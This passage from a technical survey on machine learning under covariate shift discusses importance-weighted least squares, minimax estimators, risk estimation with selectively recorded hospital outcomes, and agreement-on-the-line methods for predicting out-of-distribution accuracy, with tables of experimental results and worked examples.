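Zhang and colleagues use such powers to weight the training examples in least squares. Instead of choosing one power, they fit a model for each of several and average the models, using labelled data from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. They tested this on US birth records, predicting birth weight from 20 or so facts about mother and child. The training data came from 2016 and the target data from 2024, with 1,000 unlabelled target records. The table shows how far each method's error was above that of the best method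 in each random draw, in hundredths of a squared kilogram:

| Labelled births | No weights | Full weights | One power, chosen by weighted cross-validation | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.100 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.234 | 0.217 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, probably because births in 2016 and 2024 are so similar that weighting adds more error through variance than it removes by correcting for the shift. Averaging did best, but the differences are tiny compared with the variance of birth weight, which is about 0.3 squared kilograms.

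Zhang and colleagues also prove that unweighted least squares has the lowest error on Q in their family if the model is well-specified. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) finds a similar division for methods that add features one at a time. An ordinary criterion can be used to decide when to stop if the full model is well-specified and the shift is moderate, while a weighted method reaches the best possible rate of convergence when the model is misspecified.

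These results concern how to weight the training examples. Even a well-specified ridge model can have different best penalties for P and Q, so a developer may still want to weight the validation examples even if training doesn't require weights.

### Estimators designed for the target

A developer who knows both covariance matrices can also build the shift into the estimator. Liu, Zhang and colleagues multiply the least-squares coefficients by a matrix A, chosen to give the lowest worst-case error on Q. If β* has length at most 1, and if we use the exact noise variance instead of their upper bound, A minimises

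‖(I − A)ᵀ Σ_Q (I − A)‖ + (σ²/n) · tr(Σ_Q A Σ_P⁻¹ Aᵀ)

The first term is the largest possible error from shrinking, and the second is the error from label noise. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. Provably, no estimator can improve on the method's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The method needs Σ_P and Σ_Q, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, as well as the noise level and a limit on the size of the coefficients.

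For the earlier ridge example, with Σ_P = I, Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1.9) and σ²/n = 0.1, the best matrix keeps 55% of the first coefficient and 90% of the second. The table gives E_Q:

| Estimator | Worst β* of length 1 | β* = (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, best penalty for P | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Ridge, best penalty for Q | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.18 |

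The minimax estimator has the lowest worst-case error but a higher error than both ridge models on the actual task. It accounts for which inputs will vary on Q but not for which coefficients are small. The best ridge penalty for Q is chosen using the true β*, and would be a bad choice for other tasks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also show that, for a wide class of shifts, stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size can match the best worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring Σ_Q. For those shifts, knowing the target inputs can reduce the error by little more than a logarithmic factor.

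### When only some outcomes are known

At many hospitals, held-out data from P are incomplete because doctors record a test result only for the patients they choose to test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a model's risk on Q when this selection and a covariate shift occur together. The simplest correction divides each tested patient's weight by the probability that a similar patient gets the test. If older patients have a density ratio of 3.5 and doctors test half of them, each tested older patient gets a weight of 7.

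This makes the weights even larger, so Ulichney and Coston add a model that predicts the loss at each input. They average its predictions over the unlabelled patients from Q, then correct the average using the weighted data from P. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss model and in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

They tested the estimator on records from a database of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. The source was one hospital with a typical mix of patients, and the targets were three hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes, so that the true risk was known, their estimator had the least bias at all three targets, while a method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the risk at each one. The advantage in overall error was smaller, because at two of the targets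 a method that corrected for just one of the problems did about as well.

The true risk was unknown for the real test results, so the estimates could not be compared with it. For a blood marker of heart strain, risk estimates that ignored the covariate shift were clearly lower than those that accounted for it at two of the three hospitals, so a developer using the lower estimates might have been too optimistic.

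Ulichney and Coston evaluate one model at a time, but a developer can compare two by replacing the loss with the difference between the two models' losses. The estimator requires that the recorded inputs explain which patients doctors test. If doctors also respond to something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, every estimator Ulichney and Coston tried becomes biased.

### Agreement between models

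Another approach uses unlabelled inputs without any weights. Two classifiers' agreement is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that for neural networks, agreement on P and on Q often lies on a line that nearly matches the one for accuracy. To predict OOD accuracy, a developer would:

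1. Compute the agreement of every pair of networks on validation data from P and on unlabelled inputs from Q.
2. Put both on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Apply that line to each network's ID accuracy.

They tested this on more than 20 shifts with hundreds of networks. The last column gives the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version that also uses each network's own agreement with the others on Q:

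| Shifted data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| Wildlife photos (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
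| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 5.5 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line predicts an OOD accuracy of 87.6% for a network with 95% ID accuracy, while the line fitted with labels gives 83.5%.

The simple version cannot change a ranking, because a rising line keeps the order of the ID accuracies, but it can test whether to trust ID accuracy when choosing a model. Baek and colleagues recommend trusting it if the agreement values lie close to a line. In their data, whenever the linear fit for agreement was weak, the fit for accuracy was also weak. The test cannot determine which of two models with similar accuracy is better, and it applies only to neural networks. For other model types, such as random forests and linear classifiers, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

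### Why agreement and accuracy can separate

Comparing models' predictions reveals only the errors they do not share. If two networks both detect collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes, they may agree on every new patient and misdiagnose some of them.

In the high-dimensional theory, we can calculate the effect. Train two ridge models with the same penalty on separate training sets. Both shrink the true coefficients by the same factor, so this error cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other. The mean squared difference between their predictions is therefore twice the error from noise, and the shift multiplies it by κ. The table uses the earlier example in which γ = 1.83 and κ = 1:

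| λ | Disagreement on P | Disagreement on Q | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.276 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.512 | 0.885 |

λ = 1.5 performs better than λ = 0 on P but worse on Q. A developer who looked only at the disagreement would conclude that the shift had no effect, because the disagreement lies exactly on a line.

Lee and colleagues study disagreement in random-feature regression with random coefficients, a setting that excludes task-dependent shifts like this one. Even there, whether disagreement on P and Q lies on a line depends on the width of the models and on whether the two models share training data or random weights. When there is a line and the models have no ridge penalty, the line has the same slope as the line for risk but can have a different intercept, so predicted OOD error can be off by a constant.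 With a ridge penalty, the line is only approximate, as it is for risk.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement and nine other label-free methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, measuring the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' actual performance. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, which earlier studies had mostly used, but generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations or a different mix of people.

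### A few labels from the target

Outcomes for a random sample from Q give an unbiased estimate of R_Q without weights. The estimate remains valid even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed, which unlabelled inputs alone cannot show.

A developer can choose between two classifiers by labelling inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 4% of inputs and the better one is right in 62.5% of those cases. Labelling about 40 randomly chosen disagreements is then enough to identify the better classifier with 95% probability. Finding 40 disagreements by labelling inputs at random would take about 1,000 labels.

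Labels can also answer a question that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the example of two hospitals with different drug doses, the best penalty depended on the drug's effect, which the developer could not estimate from the first hospital's records. At the second hospital, the slope of length of stay on age is 0.2, while the unpenalised model has a slope of 1. With a noise variance of 0.25, an estimate of the hospital's slope from 50 patients' outcomes would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the estimate were one standard deviation too high, at 0.3, the developer would choose a penalty of 2.3 and cut the excess risk at the second hospital from 0.32 to 0.005.
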